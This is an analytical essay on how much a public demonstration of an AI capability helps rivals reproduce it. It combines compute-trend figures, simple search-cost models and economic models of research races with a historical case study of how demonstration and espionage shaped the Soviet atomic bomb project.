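# How much it helps to know that an AI capability is possible: existence proofs and the cost of reproducing them

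## What a follower learns from a demonstration

AI companies often show what a new system can do but keep the method secret. Rivals get no code, data or description of the design, but they learn that someone has made the system work. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that a solution exists without showing how to find it. In technology, the term means a credible demonstration that someone can achieve a capability, whether or not they reveal the method. The developer who gives the demonstration is the leader, and a developer who later tries to match it is a follower.

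If the announcement of a capability gives a follower most of what it needs, a leader protects little by hiding the method. Secrecy about methods and control over hardware matter much more if the follower learns hardly anything from the announcement. The question is practical because the lead in language models now changes quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, on a composite index of model performance, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year, but after it lost first place in February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Quick copying would explain this pattern, but so would several firms working on the same ideas at the same time, and a count of lead changes can't separate the two.

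### Wiener's fifty per cent

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) made a strong early case for the value of existence proofs. He compared scientists to codebreakers, for whom the most important thing to know is that a message is not gibberish. This is why people who want to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless strings in with the real ones. Wiener saw nature as a similar cipher. He wrote that the "largest single item of information" anyone could publish about atomic explosives was that they exist, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer "is already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer" (wording from the 1954 revised edition). He concluded that the only secret the United States might have kept about the bomb was that it was possible, and that the country had given this secret to everybody.

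Wiener did not derive the fifty per cent or say whether he meant half the time, half the money or half the thinking. It reads as a round figure for a strong conviction. But the comparison with codebreaking does explain how knowing that a solution exists could help. A codebreaker who knows that there is a message can blame each failure on a wrong key and try the next, while one who suspects the text is gibberish has to decide after each failure whether to go on.

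Wiener forecast from this that once the scientific world knows such a problem has an answer, more or less independent success will take "merely a few years anywhere in the world". (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies' reports.) He assumed that able scientists and suitable laboratories were already widely distributed, a premise that people who quote the fifty per cent tend to leave out. He rejected the American faith in national "know-how", pointing out that Bohr was a Dane, Fermi an Italian and Szilard a Hungarian. Yet he granted on the next page that the United States had the world's most highly developed technique for combining large numbers of scientists and large sums of money in a single project, and nobody acquires that technique by learning that a bomb is possible.

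### The case that execution decides

The opposing view is that most of the cost of a hard technical project comes from carrying it out, and that knowing it can be done doesn't reduce that cost. In AI, the cost is mainly computing, so it helps to know what the computing is used for.

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer has it predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the parameters after each error to make later predictions slightly better. In a second stage, the developer turns the predictor into a usable assistant using worked examples, human ratings, and trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

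Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is the usual measure of a training run's size because it determines how many chips the developer must run and for how long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, tentatively estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, based on data up to May 2024.

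Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by reproducing what the leaders invent. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay accepts that there may be "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough persuades others that they can do it too and they put in more effort, but it doubts that these effects make up for a tenfold gap. Even a firm that understood a rival's method perfectly on the day of release would have to launch its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not freed them from experimenting.

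The point about the training run is hard to dispute. The point about experiments is weaker, because a firm's experimental budget covers its own original work as well as its attempts to reproduce other people's, and nobody knows how large that budget would have been if the leaders had not demonstrated anything. Epoch AI's essay is also about who can compete at the frontier, which keeps moving. A follower that only wants to match the performance of a fixed capability, by any route, has an easier task, so the essay's pessimism does not fully apply to it.

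People who run AI projects are similarly divided. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in December 2024, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese developers could close the gap in months rather than years, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Dataconomy quotes him as saying that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it. Both men run companies that would like credit for inventing, and the "copying" they describe includes using published papers and downloadable models as well as knowing that something works. By contrast, Dataconomy reports that Justin Lin, then a technical lead at Alibaba, attributed Chinese firms' poor odds of overtaking American ones to the size of American computing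 infrastructure, which is ten to a hundred times that of China.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Wiener's conclusion applies only if followers have the laboratories, and the execution argument is about followers who don't. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, found some support for both views in the models that came after OpenAI's GPT-3. Access to compute was a significant barrier, and publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped the followers up.

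### Delay, search and execution

A follower faces a delay before it decides to commit serious money, a search cost, and an execution cost. The search cost is what it spends finding out which approach works, including failed attempts. The execution cost is what it spends on compute, materials, data, and engineering to carry out the right approach once it is known. Much of the disagreement about how much a demonstration helps comes from failing to separate these three.

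An existence proof shortens the delay by raising a follower's belief that the goal can be reached at all, which can be called the feasibility update. A research director who could not justify a large budget for a long shot can justify it once a rival has succeeded. This saves time but does not by itself save money, since the follower pays the same costs earlier and may pay more if it hurries.

A demonstration makes search cheaper if it lets the follower rule out approaches it had thought might work. How many it can rule out depends on what the result reveals. Onlookers learn much more about where a language model's ability comes from by seeing it write for a minute before it answers hard questions than by seeing only a test score. Search in AI is itself expensive because it requires experiments that use compute. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption* (2025)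 quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that compute matters for the final training run and also for all the experiments behind each new algorithm. A follower that can skip failed experiments therefore saves time on the same chips that the final run will need.

A third proposed saving, targeted hiring, is harder to attribute to the demonstration alone. A demonstration shows which team succeeded, so a rival knows whose staff to approach. People who have done the work can say which approaches failed, which reduces search, and they bring practical skill, which reduces the work of execution. But they are bringing the method, or part of it. The existence proof prompted the hire and showed the follower where to look, and the rest of the saving comes from the knowledge and skill of the person hired.

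A hypothetical project costs 100 million dollars, 30 million for search and 70 million for execution. If a demonstration removed every failed experiment but did not change the cost of execution, the follower would still pay at least 70 million. If Wiener's fifty per cent is a claim about money, it can be true only of projects in which search makes up at least half the cost.

### The ladder of information

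A bare demonstration is one of several sources of information a follower may have, and these can be ranked by how much they contain.

| Rung | What the follower has | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | A report, true or false, that someone has succeeded | Some delay, at the risk of chasing something unreal |
| Demonstration | Credible evidence of the result, method hidden | Delay; search, as far as the result hints at the method |
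| Outline | The general approach, without the details | Delay and much of the search |
| Full recipe | Design, settings, data and procedure | Nearly all the search; the cost of botched attempts |
| Working artefact | The thing itself, or the use of it | Search and part of execution |

The lowest rung, leaks, and incomplete results are all partial existence proofs. They give a follower more reason to believe a capability is possible, but they don't prove it.

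The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) offers terms for the harm that information on the different rungs can do. A data hazard is the risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is the risk from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" requires. He adds that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone will replicate it. This puts two rungs under one heading, since "use fission" is an outline that names the method, while an explosion seen from a distance is a demonstration that need not reveal it. The condition that the developer be "suitably prepared" has the same role in Bostrom's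 argument as widely distributed laboratories have in Wiener's.

Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which bears on search. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to consider, and a public discussion that singles out the most potent ones narrows the search, even if every fact in it was already published. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that there is something worth finding. Bostrom lists these harms as possibilities and expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are, so his paper can't settle the size of Wiener's effect.

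Real cases seldom fit a single level of disclosure. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists open publication, replication (rebuilding a system by the same design), theft and leaks among the channels by which AI work spreads, and one follower may use several of them within a year. Leaders also disclose some details while withholding others. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's chains of thought but said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Followers therefore learned part of the method as well as what the model could do.

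Public products complicate the ladder further because they allow distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Strictly, the new model trains on the probabilities that the other assigns to every possible next word, but the term is now commonly used for training on finished text, which any paying customer can collect. A public chatbot therefore demonstrates a capability and also gives followers something they can partly copy from, whereas a nuclear test gave foreign observers no working bomb to take apart. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and had revoked accounts, though it declined to give details when asked for evidence about DeepSeek. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but this saving comes from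 access to the model's outputs, not from knowing that the capability exists.

### What the follower would have done anyway

The benefit of a demonstration to a follower is the difference between how the follower did and how it would have done if the leader had kept quiet. Most commentary compares the follower with the leader instead, which wrongly counts savings from everything that got cheaper in the meantime as part of the demonstration's effect.

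The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed in the first stage of training to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower that matches a leader two years later with a ninth of the compute has only kept pace with the trend, so its success is no evidence that the demonstration saved it any compute. A follower that starts a year sooner because of a demonstration needs about three times as much compute. For models from 2023 to 2025 that were catching up with a level already reached, the paper estimates a much steeper fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. That figure would be a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a demonstration, because followers in those years had seen the leaders' results, read their papers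 and in some cases probably trained on their outputs. Subtracting it would remove part of the effect being measured.

The follower might also have reached the result without the demonstration. Wiener gives an example from his war work. An integral equation he had helped to solve also came up in at least two other military projects. The projects were under different levels of secrecy and could not share information, so it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to make the results available to all three. He estimated that this caused a delay of six months to a year, and probably considerably more. Wiener meant the story as an argument for sharing, and it does support sharing, but it is also a case of multiple discovery, in which separate groups reach the same result at about the same time, and none of these groups needed an existence proof.

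Finally, how much a follower learns depends on what it believed beforehand. A laboratory that already put the chance of success at 90% learns little from seeing a rival reach the goal, while one that had shelved the work as hopeless may resume it within a week. Firms seldom publish such estimates before a rival's announcement, and their staff's later recollections are a poor substitute.

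## Formal models of search when nobody knows whether the goal is reachable

A numerical example shows how much a follower's earlier beliefs matter. Suppose a team wants a new capability and can think of ten approaches. Testing an approach uses 1 unit of resources and always shows correctly whether it works. The team believes there is a probability p that exactly one of the ten works, and that otherwise none does. It can't tell which approach is most likely to work, so it tests them in random order until one works or it has tried all ten.

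### Ten approaches

If one approach works, it is equally likely to come up at any point in the order, so the team needs (1 + 2 + ... + 10)/10 = 5.5 tests on average. If none works, the team pays for all ten. A project therefore costs 5.5p + 10(1 − p) on average. Since only a fraction p of such projects succeed, dividing by p gives the spending per success:

cost per success = 5.5 + 10(1 − p)/p

At p = 0.3 this comes to 5.5 + 10 × 0.7/0.3, or 28.8 units. Out of ten such projects, three succeed. The other seven each use 10 units and fail, which adds 70/3 = 23.3 units per success to the 5.5 that the success itself takes.

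A credible demonstration by someone else sets p to 1, which removes the term for failed projects and lowers the expected number of approaches tried to 5.5. If the demonstration also reveals enough about the method to rule out six approaches, and the right one is among the remaining four, the expected number falls to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

| Belief before the demonstration | Search cost per success | Saved by the feasibility update | Saved by pruning to four |
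|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.5 | 90.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 28.8 | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 15.5 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 0 | 3.0 |

A team that was already certain of success gains nothing from the feasibility update. A demonstration can help it only by pruning the search, which saves 3 units, so one that gives no hint of the method doesn't help it at all. For a team that gave success a 10% chance, the update saves thirty times as much as the pruning. Laboratories that started with different estimates can therefore honestly disagree about whether the same demonstration helped.

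The 23.3 units are an average over projects that could have worked and projects that never could. If the goal is reachable, a team that would have searched to the end anyway finds the answer after 5.5 tests on average, with or without a demonstration. The saving is money that would otherwise have gone into impossible projects. Every capability that someone has demonstrated was possible all along, so this saving won't appear in the accounts of a follower that would have searched regardless.

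What the update can change in such a case is whether the team starts. At p = 0.3 the search breaks even only if the capability is worth at least 28.8 units. A team that values it at 25 stays out, and after the demonstration it goes in, expecting to pay 5.5. (A false demonstration would send the same team through all ten tests for nothing.)

The split between belief and pruning also depends on which comes first. Suppose the team gets a reliable list of four candidates before anyone has proved that the thing can be done, while p is still 0.3. Its cost per success falls from 28.8 to 2.5 + 4 × 0.7/0.3, or 11.8. The list saves 17 units, and a later demonstration saves another 9.3. The total saving is 26.3 in either order, but the part due to just knowing that success is possible is 23.3 if the demonstration comes first and 9.3 if the list does. So when a follower had both hints and proof, we can't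 assign a single value to the proof alone.

### Adding the cost of execution

Once the team finds the right approach, it still has to carry it out at full scale. Suppose this takes another 20 units, which the team uses only if the search succeeds. The totals become 48.8 units before the demonstration, 25.5 after the feasibility update, and 22.5 after both the update and pruning.

The update saves the same number of units as before, but they are a smaller share of the total. With an execution cost of 20 units, it cuts the search cost by 81% and the total by 48%. The second figure is close to Wiener's fifty per cent only because of the numbers chosen here. With an execution cost of 200 units, the total falls from 228.8 to 205.5, a saving of 10%. A team that was certain from the start gains only from pruning, which saves 12% of its total when execution costs 20 units and about 1.5% when it costs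 200.

The example assumed that a test takes little compute, which is reasonable only where small experiments can separate good approaches from bad ones. In that case, the result seems bad for followers in AI if most of their compute goes on the final training run. But some methods may show their worth only at full size. Each test then takes 20 units of compute, and the successful test is itself the finished system. The compute per success is 577 units at p = 0.3, 110 after the update and 50 after pruning. The update again saves 81%, and here the whole saving is in compute.

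How much compute a demonstration saves depends on how much goes into failed attempts and whether the demonstration would have prevented them, so knowing the total compute a capability takes is not enough. The experimental budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggest that failed attempts can take a large share of compute even at companies following others, though part of that spending is on original work.

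### Hazard rates and growing pessimism

Economists who study research races usually model the time until success instead of a list of approaches. They mainly use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a project succeeds, given that it hasn't succeeded yet. A project with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year takes ten years on average.

A constant rate keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also means that a firm that has worked for eight years without success is no closer to the goal than one that has just started. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls this property memorylessness and notes that it makes a firm's accumulated knowledge irrelevant to its behaviour during the race.

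Early models also assumed that firms know the hazard rate, which amounts to assuming that the innovation is feasible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) dropped that assumption. In the simplest version, used in Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, the hazard rate is either zero, so that no amount of spending will ever help, or some positive number. Firms don't know which, and the longer they work without a result, the more likely they think it is that the rate is zero.

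How fast they lose heart depends on how informative a failure is. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, divide time into periods and apply Bayes' rule after each unsuccessful trial. If a firm's belief in feasibility is a, and a trial would succeed with probability q if the project is feasible, then after a failure the belief falls to

a(1 − q) / [(1 − a) + a(1 − q)]

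Two firms each start out 90% confident that a project is feasible. The first believes that each trial in a feasible project has a one-in-ten chance of working, and the second believes the chance is one in a hundred. After fifty failures, the first firm's confidence falls to about 4%, while the second is still about 84% confident because it never expected quick results. If a rival then succeeds, both firms become 100% confident, which is a large change for the first and a small one for the second.

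In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they reduce their investment and may leave the race. At any given level of belief, each firm works harder when it has more competitors. But firms in these models see each other's failures as well as their own, so beliefs fall faster when more firms are trying. In Hussain's version, extra rivals raise research effort in the short run and lower it in the long run. He also finds that a firm's effort equals the probability it assigns to the goal being feasible multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain. A firm that is 30% sure works at 30% of full intensity, and since cost in his model rises with the square of effort, it spends only 9% as much. His race ends at the first success, so the rule doesn't directly describe a follower, but it shows how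 strongly doubt can hold back investment before anyone has a result.

*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) models a firm that quits when its belief that the project is feasible, multiplied by the hazard rate of a feasible project and the value of the prize, falls below the running cost. If the hazard rate is 0.1 a year, the prize is worth 40 units and the cost is 1 unit a year, the firm quits when its belief falls to 25%. A firm that starts at 60% and works alone quits after about 15 years without success. If it can also watch an equally unsuccessful rival, it quits in half that time.

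The ten-approach team, by contrast, should finish its list if it was right to start. After nine failures, its belief that any approach works has fallen from 30% to 4%, but the chance that the next test succeeds has risen from 3% to 4% because only one candidate is left. In a constant-hazard model, the firm has no finite list to work through, so each failure makes it less hopeful without narrowing the search. Real laboratories are somewhere in between. They rule out some approaches but keep thinking of new ones, and an experiment may fail only because someone chose the wrong settings.

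The firms in these models all see each other's failures. AI developers seldom do, and they have some reason to hide their own. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) describes a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm that has hit a dead end may keep quiet about it, because it benefits when its competitor wastes resources there. A demonstration shows that the goal is reachable but doesn't reveal these dead ends, so a follower may still spend resources discovering ones that the leader found years before.

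### A rival's success as good and bad news

When a rival gets partway to the goal, the follower is discouraged because it is now less likely to win. But the rival's progress also suggests that the task is easier than the follower had thought, which encourages it to continue. Choi sums up this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" The first effect is always present, but the second arises only when firms are unsure of the hazard rate (the chance of succeeding in a given period), so earlier models did not include it.

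In those earlier models, followers had fairly poor prospects. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to drive rivals out, depending on whether the firm behind has a way to leapfrog the leader. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a milder effect in a two-stage race, where the leader works harder than the follower and both speed up if the follower draws level. With Choi's uncertainty added, a follower can speed up while still behind.

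Dosis and Muthoo show that whether a rival's success encourages or discourages a firm depends heavily on the size of the prize. In their model, two firms race to complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to complete both takes everything. When one firm finishes the research stage, both know for certain that it can be done. The other firm still drops out if the product's value is low, but it stays in and works at full effort if the value is high.

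Suppose that in their set-up each stage of a feasible project has a one-in-ten chance of success per period, and each period of work costs 1 unit. The two stages then cost 20 units on average, so a firm with no competitor would go ahead for any prize above 20. A firm still in the research stage, with its rival already in development, needs a prize of about 32.7, because the rival will probably finish first. For prizes between those figures, the follower gives up because it is behind, even though it knows the project is feasible and would pursue it if it had no rival.

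The leader would prefer the rival to give up, so its expected payoff drops sharply once the product is valuable enough for the rival to stay in. Firms foresee this, so near that threshold a slightly less valuable product can attract more early research than a slightly more valuable one. For the same reason, a leader has a motive to hide its progress. Choi suggests that his model may explain why firms shelve innovations, presumably because using one would show rivals that the problem is easier than they feared.

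Dosis and Muthoo quote Choi's remark that every firm might prefer the others to enter the race first, and that a firm that had dropped out could return once the remaining firm succeeded at the intermediate stage. A follower can also learn from a rival that has not yet succeeded. In Awaya and Krishna's model, a well-informed company quits early if its private evidence is bad, so a startup that sees the company still spending has reason to be optimistic without having seen any result.

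Dosis and Muthoo give the historical example of high-temperature superconductivity. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller announced that a ceramic material conducts electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which physicists had thought impossible. The following year another team reported superconductivity at about 90 kelvin. Dosis and Muthoo quote a history in which hundreds of scientists "went on a work rampage". The rush fits Choi's encouraging effect, but it isn't a clean test of knowing only that something is possible, because Bednorz and Müller had also announced what kind of material to look at. That is at least an outline on the ladder of information.

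A firm that works harder after a rival's success may be trying to close the gap, without having changed its mind about what is possible. In Doraszelski's model, firms accumulate knowledge as they work, and under some conditions the firm that is behind tries harder to catch up. This can happen even if no firm ever doubted that the goal was reachable.

### Proving a breakthrough without revealing the method

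A leader in a race that can choose what to reveal faces a problem similar to that of an AI company that publishes a system's results but keeps its workings secret. In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) studied a race in which a firm can prove it has made a breakthrough without leaking any of the technology. His examples are audited drug trials published without details of the drug, Samsung's video of its folding phone, and SpaceX's rocket launches.

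Two firms compete for a patent that requires two breakthroughs. Each chooses how hard to work from moment to moment. Effort is the hazard rate of the next breakthrough, and its cost rises with the square of effort. Kocourek begins with the case where each firm can see how far the other has got, and Proposition 1 of the paper gives two inequalities:

- A firm without a breakthrough works less hard if its rival has one than if neither has.
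- A firm with a breakthrough works harder if its rival has one too than if the rival has none.

Solving his equations for one case shows the size of these effects. With the patent's value and the cost parameter both set to 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, a firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by nearly a third, from about 0.35 to 0.25, when its rival makes one. A firm that already has a breakthrough responds to the same news by raising its effort by nearly half, from about 0.47 to 0.70.

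Kocourek then lets firms keep their progress private. A firm without a breakthrough gradually reduces its effort as it comes to suspect that its rival has one. It never becomes certain, because a rival that had been ahead for long would probably have patented by now. Once the firm makes its own breakthrough, its effort jumps and keeps rising.

A firm that discloses a breakthrough turns its rival's suspicion into knowledge. This helps the firm as long as the rival has nothing, but hurts it if the rival has a breakthrough or soon makes one. The disclosing firm also ends up less well informed than its rival, because a firm that has seen its rival's proof never reveals its own success. The decision therefore depends on how long the rival is likely to stay behind. Firms disclose at once only when research is hard, and never disclose when it is easy. When the difficulty is in between, they disclose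 only with some probability, because each hopes the other will go first.

A project's difficulty here is the cost parameter times the discount rate, divided by the value of the patent, so a project is harder if it costs more, the firms are more impatient or the patent is worth less. Firms never disclose below about 0.11 on this scale and disclose immediately above about 0.17. In terms of profit, they never disclose if a firm with no competitor, starting from scratch, would expect to earn more than 34.8% of the patent's value, and they disclose immediately if it would expect to earn less than 26.3%. Kocourek computed these thresholds numerically, and they change when he alters the cost function or makes the firms unequal.

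Every firm in Kocourek's model knows that the patent can be won, and any firm that keeps working will eventually succeed, so a firm that sees proof of a rival's breakthrough learns only who is ahead. Kocourek acknowledges in his conclusion that disclosure might also show rivals that a solution exists, but he sets this aside. His model therefore includes Choi's discouraging effect, which benefits the disclosing firm, but omits the encouraging effect, which would hurt it.

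That matters most for his result about hard research. In the model, a hard project is one that is slow and expensive compared with the prize, but in practice people also tend to doubt that such projects can succeed. The more they doubt it, the more they learn from a proof of success. A firm that followed Kocourek's advice on a project its rivals thought hopeless could therefore attract competitors. He also leaves out that disclosure may help a firm raise money, an obvious reason for an AI company to show what it has.

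### When second place pays

In Kocourek's model, as in most models of research races, the winner takes the whole prize. This assumption suits patents but not AI, where several companies sell language models at the same time, including some that have never led. Second place is worth less than first but still worth something, which weakens the discouraging effect.

In the numerical version of Dosis and Muthoo's race, the follower needed a prize of 32.7 units because the leader would probably take it first. If a late finisher can earn 20 units from its own customers, that covers the average cost of the two stages, and the follower can carry on whatever the leader does. The encouraging effect stays the same, because in both cases the follower is certain that the goal is reachable.

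*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) removes the rivalry. Players choose between a safe option and a risky one that is either good for everybody or worthless for everybody, such as oil companies deciding whether to explore a new site. The first strike proves that the site is good, and then all the companies drill there. Because they aren't competing, news of a success can only encourage them. But before the first strike, every company would like the others to pay for the exploration, so together they do too little of it. The more useful a demonstration is to followers, the less a firm may want to provide it, unless going first brings its own reward.

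Das and Klein model the cases in between, in which the first of two firms to succeed gets between half and all of a prize and the other gets the rest. The firms choose between an established research method and a new one that may turn out to be useless. If one firm would be better than the other at using the new method, success comes soonest on average when the winner's share is between these extremes. The weaker firm persists with the new method for too long if the winner's share is too large, and gives up on it too early if the share is too small. However, the losing firm in their model collects its share without building anything, while a follower in AI has to produce a working system before it can earn.

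The ten-approach example includes that requirement. Suppose a firm has no hope of being first and expects second place to be worth 30 units. With p = 0.3 and an execution cost of 20, it would have to spend 48.8 units per success, so it stays out. After a demonstration, the cost falls to 25.5, or 22.5 if the demonstration also narrows the field to four approaches, and the firm goes ahead. The demonstration raises the firm's spending from nothing to about 25 units, and the firm is better off for spending them.

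## The Soviet atomic bomb: demonstration, espionage and publication

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. People who agree with Wiener that the only real secret was that a bomb could work cite those four years as evidence, and so do people who think spies gave Stalin the bomb. The Soviet project had the demonstration, stolen reports, an official American account of the work and captured German uranium, so we can't tell from the date of the test which of them mattered. But they arrived at different times, and the Soviet government responded to them very differently.

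### A small project, 1941 to 1945

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear fission before they received any secret reports. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton studied chain reactions from 1939 and had estimated by 1941 how much uranium a bomb would need. Their estimate built on an article published in 1940 by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same article for the secret memorandum that led to the British bomb project. This was a multiple discovery, and neither group had seen any proof that a bomb would work.

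Holloway counts four countries that made decisions about the bomb during the war. The United States and Britain decided to build one, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany decided not to go ahead. So governments took the idea seriously, and two of them committed to building a bomb, before anyone had demonstrated one.

The Soviet Union was also the kind of prepared developer Wiener and Bostrom had in mind. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) lists the institutes that trained the project's later leaders, including one in Leningrad that had Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for studying atomic nuclei. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books rates Soviet nuclear physics less highly and notes that the cyclotron did not operate normally until the end of 1940.

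In July 1941 a committee of British physicists told their government that a bomb was feasible and might take two or three years to build. A Soviet agent in London had passed the findings to Moscow by October, but nobody there acted on them. Holloway's explanation is that the German army was advancing on Moscow and that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the British had planted the report. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, gives another reason, based on Soviet documents published since the late 1990s. An intelligence officer proposed a committee of scientists to assess the reports, but Beria let the proposal drop because he feared a quarrel with Britain.

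In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. This is an example of Bostrom's warning that clumsy secrecy can tell an adversary where to look. But according to Zhang, when military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences that year about military uses of atomic energy, the Academy replied that they were unlikely during the war.

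On 28 September 1942, Stalin approved a research project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the Leningrad physicist who led it, first saw the spies' reports that autumn, about a year after the British findings had reached Moscow. He concluded that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and America in every part of the field. In March 1943 he wrote to the official Mikhail Pervukhin that the material had allowed his researchers "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases", as quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995).

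The project grew slowly. Holloway estimates that in early 1945 it employed at most about a thousand people, roughly as many as the failed German effort. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for more staff, but they requested only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support workers.

### What the spies supplied

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, reported to Moscow on the British project and then, from 1944, on Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed on information about the bombs' design. Other agents reported on the reactors and factories.

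The spies' reports let Kurchatov narrow his search. Before the war Soviet physicists had considered many kinds of reactor and settled on one that used enriched uranium and ordinary water. Zhang shows that by July 1943 reports from abroad had turned them back to graphite and heavy-water reactors, which don't need enriched uranium. Reports from January 1943 also described the methods Britain and America had tried for enriching uranium and identified diffusion as the most important. Kurchatov made diffusion his first choice that summer, and his researchers skipped the early experiments.

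The spies also gave the Soviet team approaches it had not been considering. Reports from the end of 1942 described plutonium, which a reactor makes from a form of uranium that Soviet physicists had thought useless. Plutonium offered a route to a bomb that didn't involve enriching uranium. The team also first learned of the implosion method of setting off a bomb through spies, and the 1949 bomb used both plutonium and implosion. The ten-approach example leaves out this kind of help, because any approach that works is assumed to be on the team's list already. A demonstration alone can't provide it either, except to someone who can infer the method from the result.

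Holloway singles out the information about plutonium that Fuchs sent from Los Alamos. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study, and Fuchs told them of a difficulty in using it that they could not have discovered by experiment until their own reactors had produced some. These few pages may have saved them more time than any other text they obtained.

Secrecy and doubts about reliability also reduced the value of the reports. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that the reports existed, so he presented what he had learned as his own suggestions and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Some scientists assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but according to The New York Review of Books, Khariton and his colleagues had to check all of it because they couldn't be sure it was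 reliable. They therefore repeated part of the work that they could have skipped if they had trusted the description.

Zhang compares the project's work on two enrichment methods, diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Soviet researchers learned about electromagnetic separation only in January 1944, had fewer reports about it, and reached a comparable stage with it about a year later than with diffusion. But they also started work on it later, so the gap may not be due only to having fewer reports.

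### Hiroshima and the decision to commit

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a nine-member Special Committee under Beria and a directorate to manage the new plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951, according to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The project had grown several hundredfold in six years, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

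None of this followed from a new discovery about how to build a bomb. By June 1945 the Soviet government had Fuchs's description of the design, and its agents had reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July. It had known for nearly four years that British scientists thought a bomb feasible. Detailed information about the method had not been enough to make it commit before August 1945.

The project's jump from a request for 400 extra people to a national priority is hard to explain without Hiroshima. The end of the war, rather than the bomb, may have freed the resources, but Beria and Kurchatov made their modest request in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered. Still, the three months between that request and Hiroshima are a short time in which to judge a government's intentions, particularly when it was moving half a million troops east to fight Japan.

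Kurchatov learned much less from the demonstration, because espionage had mostly convinced him more than a year before Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible. Zhang quotes him as saying in May 1944 that the method of making atomic bombs was now clearly established, and that the widespread Soviet opinion that the problem had no technical solution was wrong. He based this on foreign reports and on his own laboratory's calculations and experiments.

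Beria, who controlled the project, was less sure. Carnegie Quarterly cites a KGB officer's recollection that Beria suspected from the start that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union spend huge sums on work with no future. If that is right, two people within a single follower held very different beliefs about the same project, and the scientist's confidence made little difference until Beria came to share it. The models of research races leave out this kind of disagreement because they treat each firm as having one belief.

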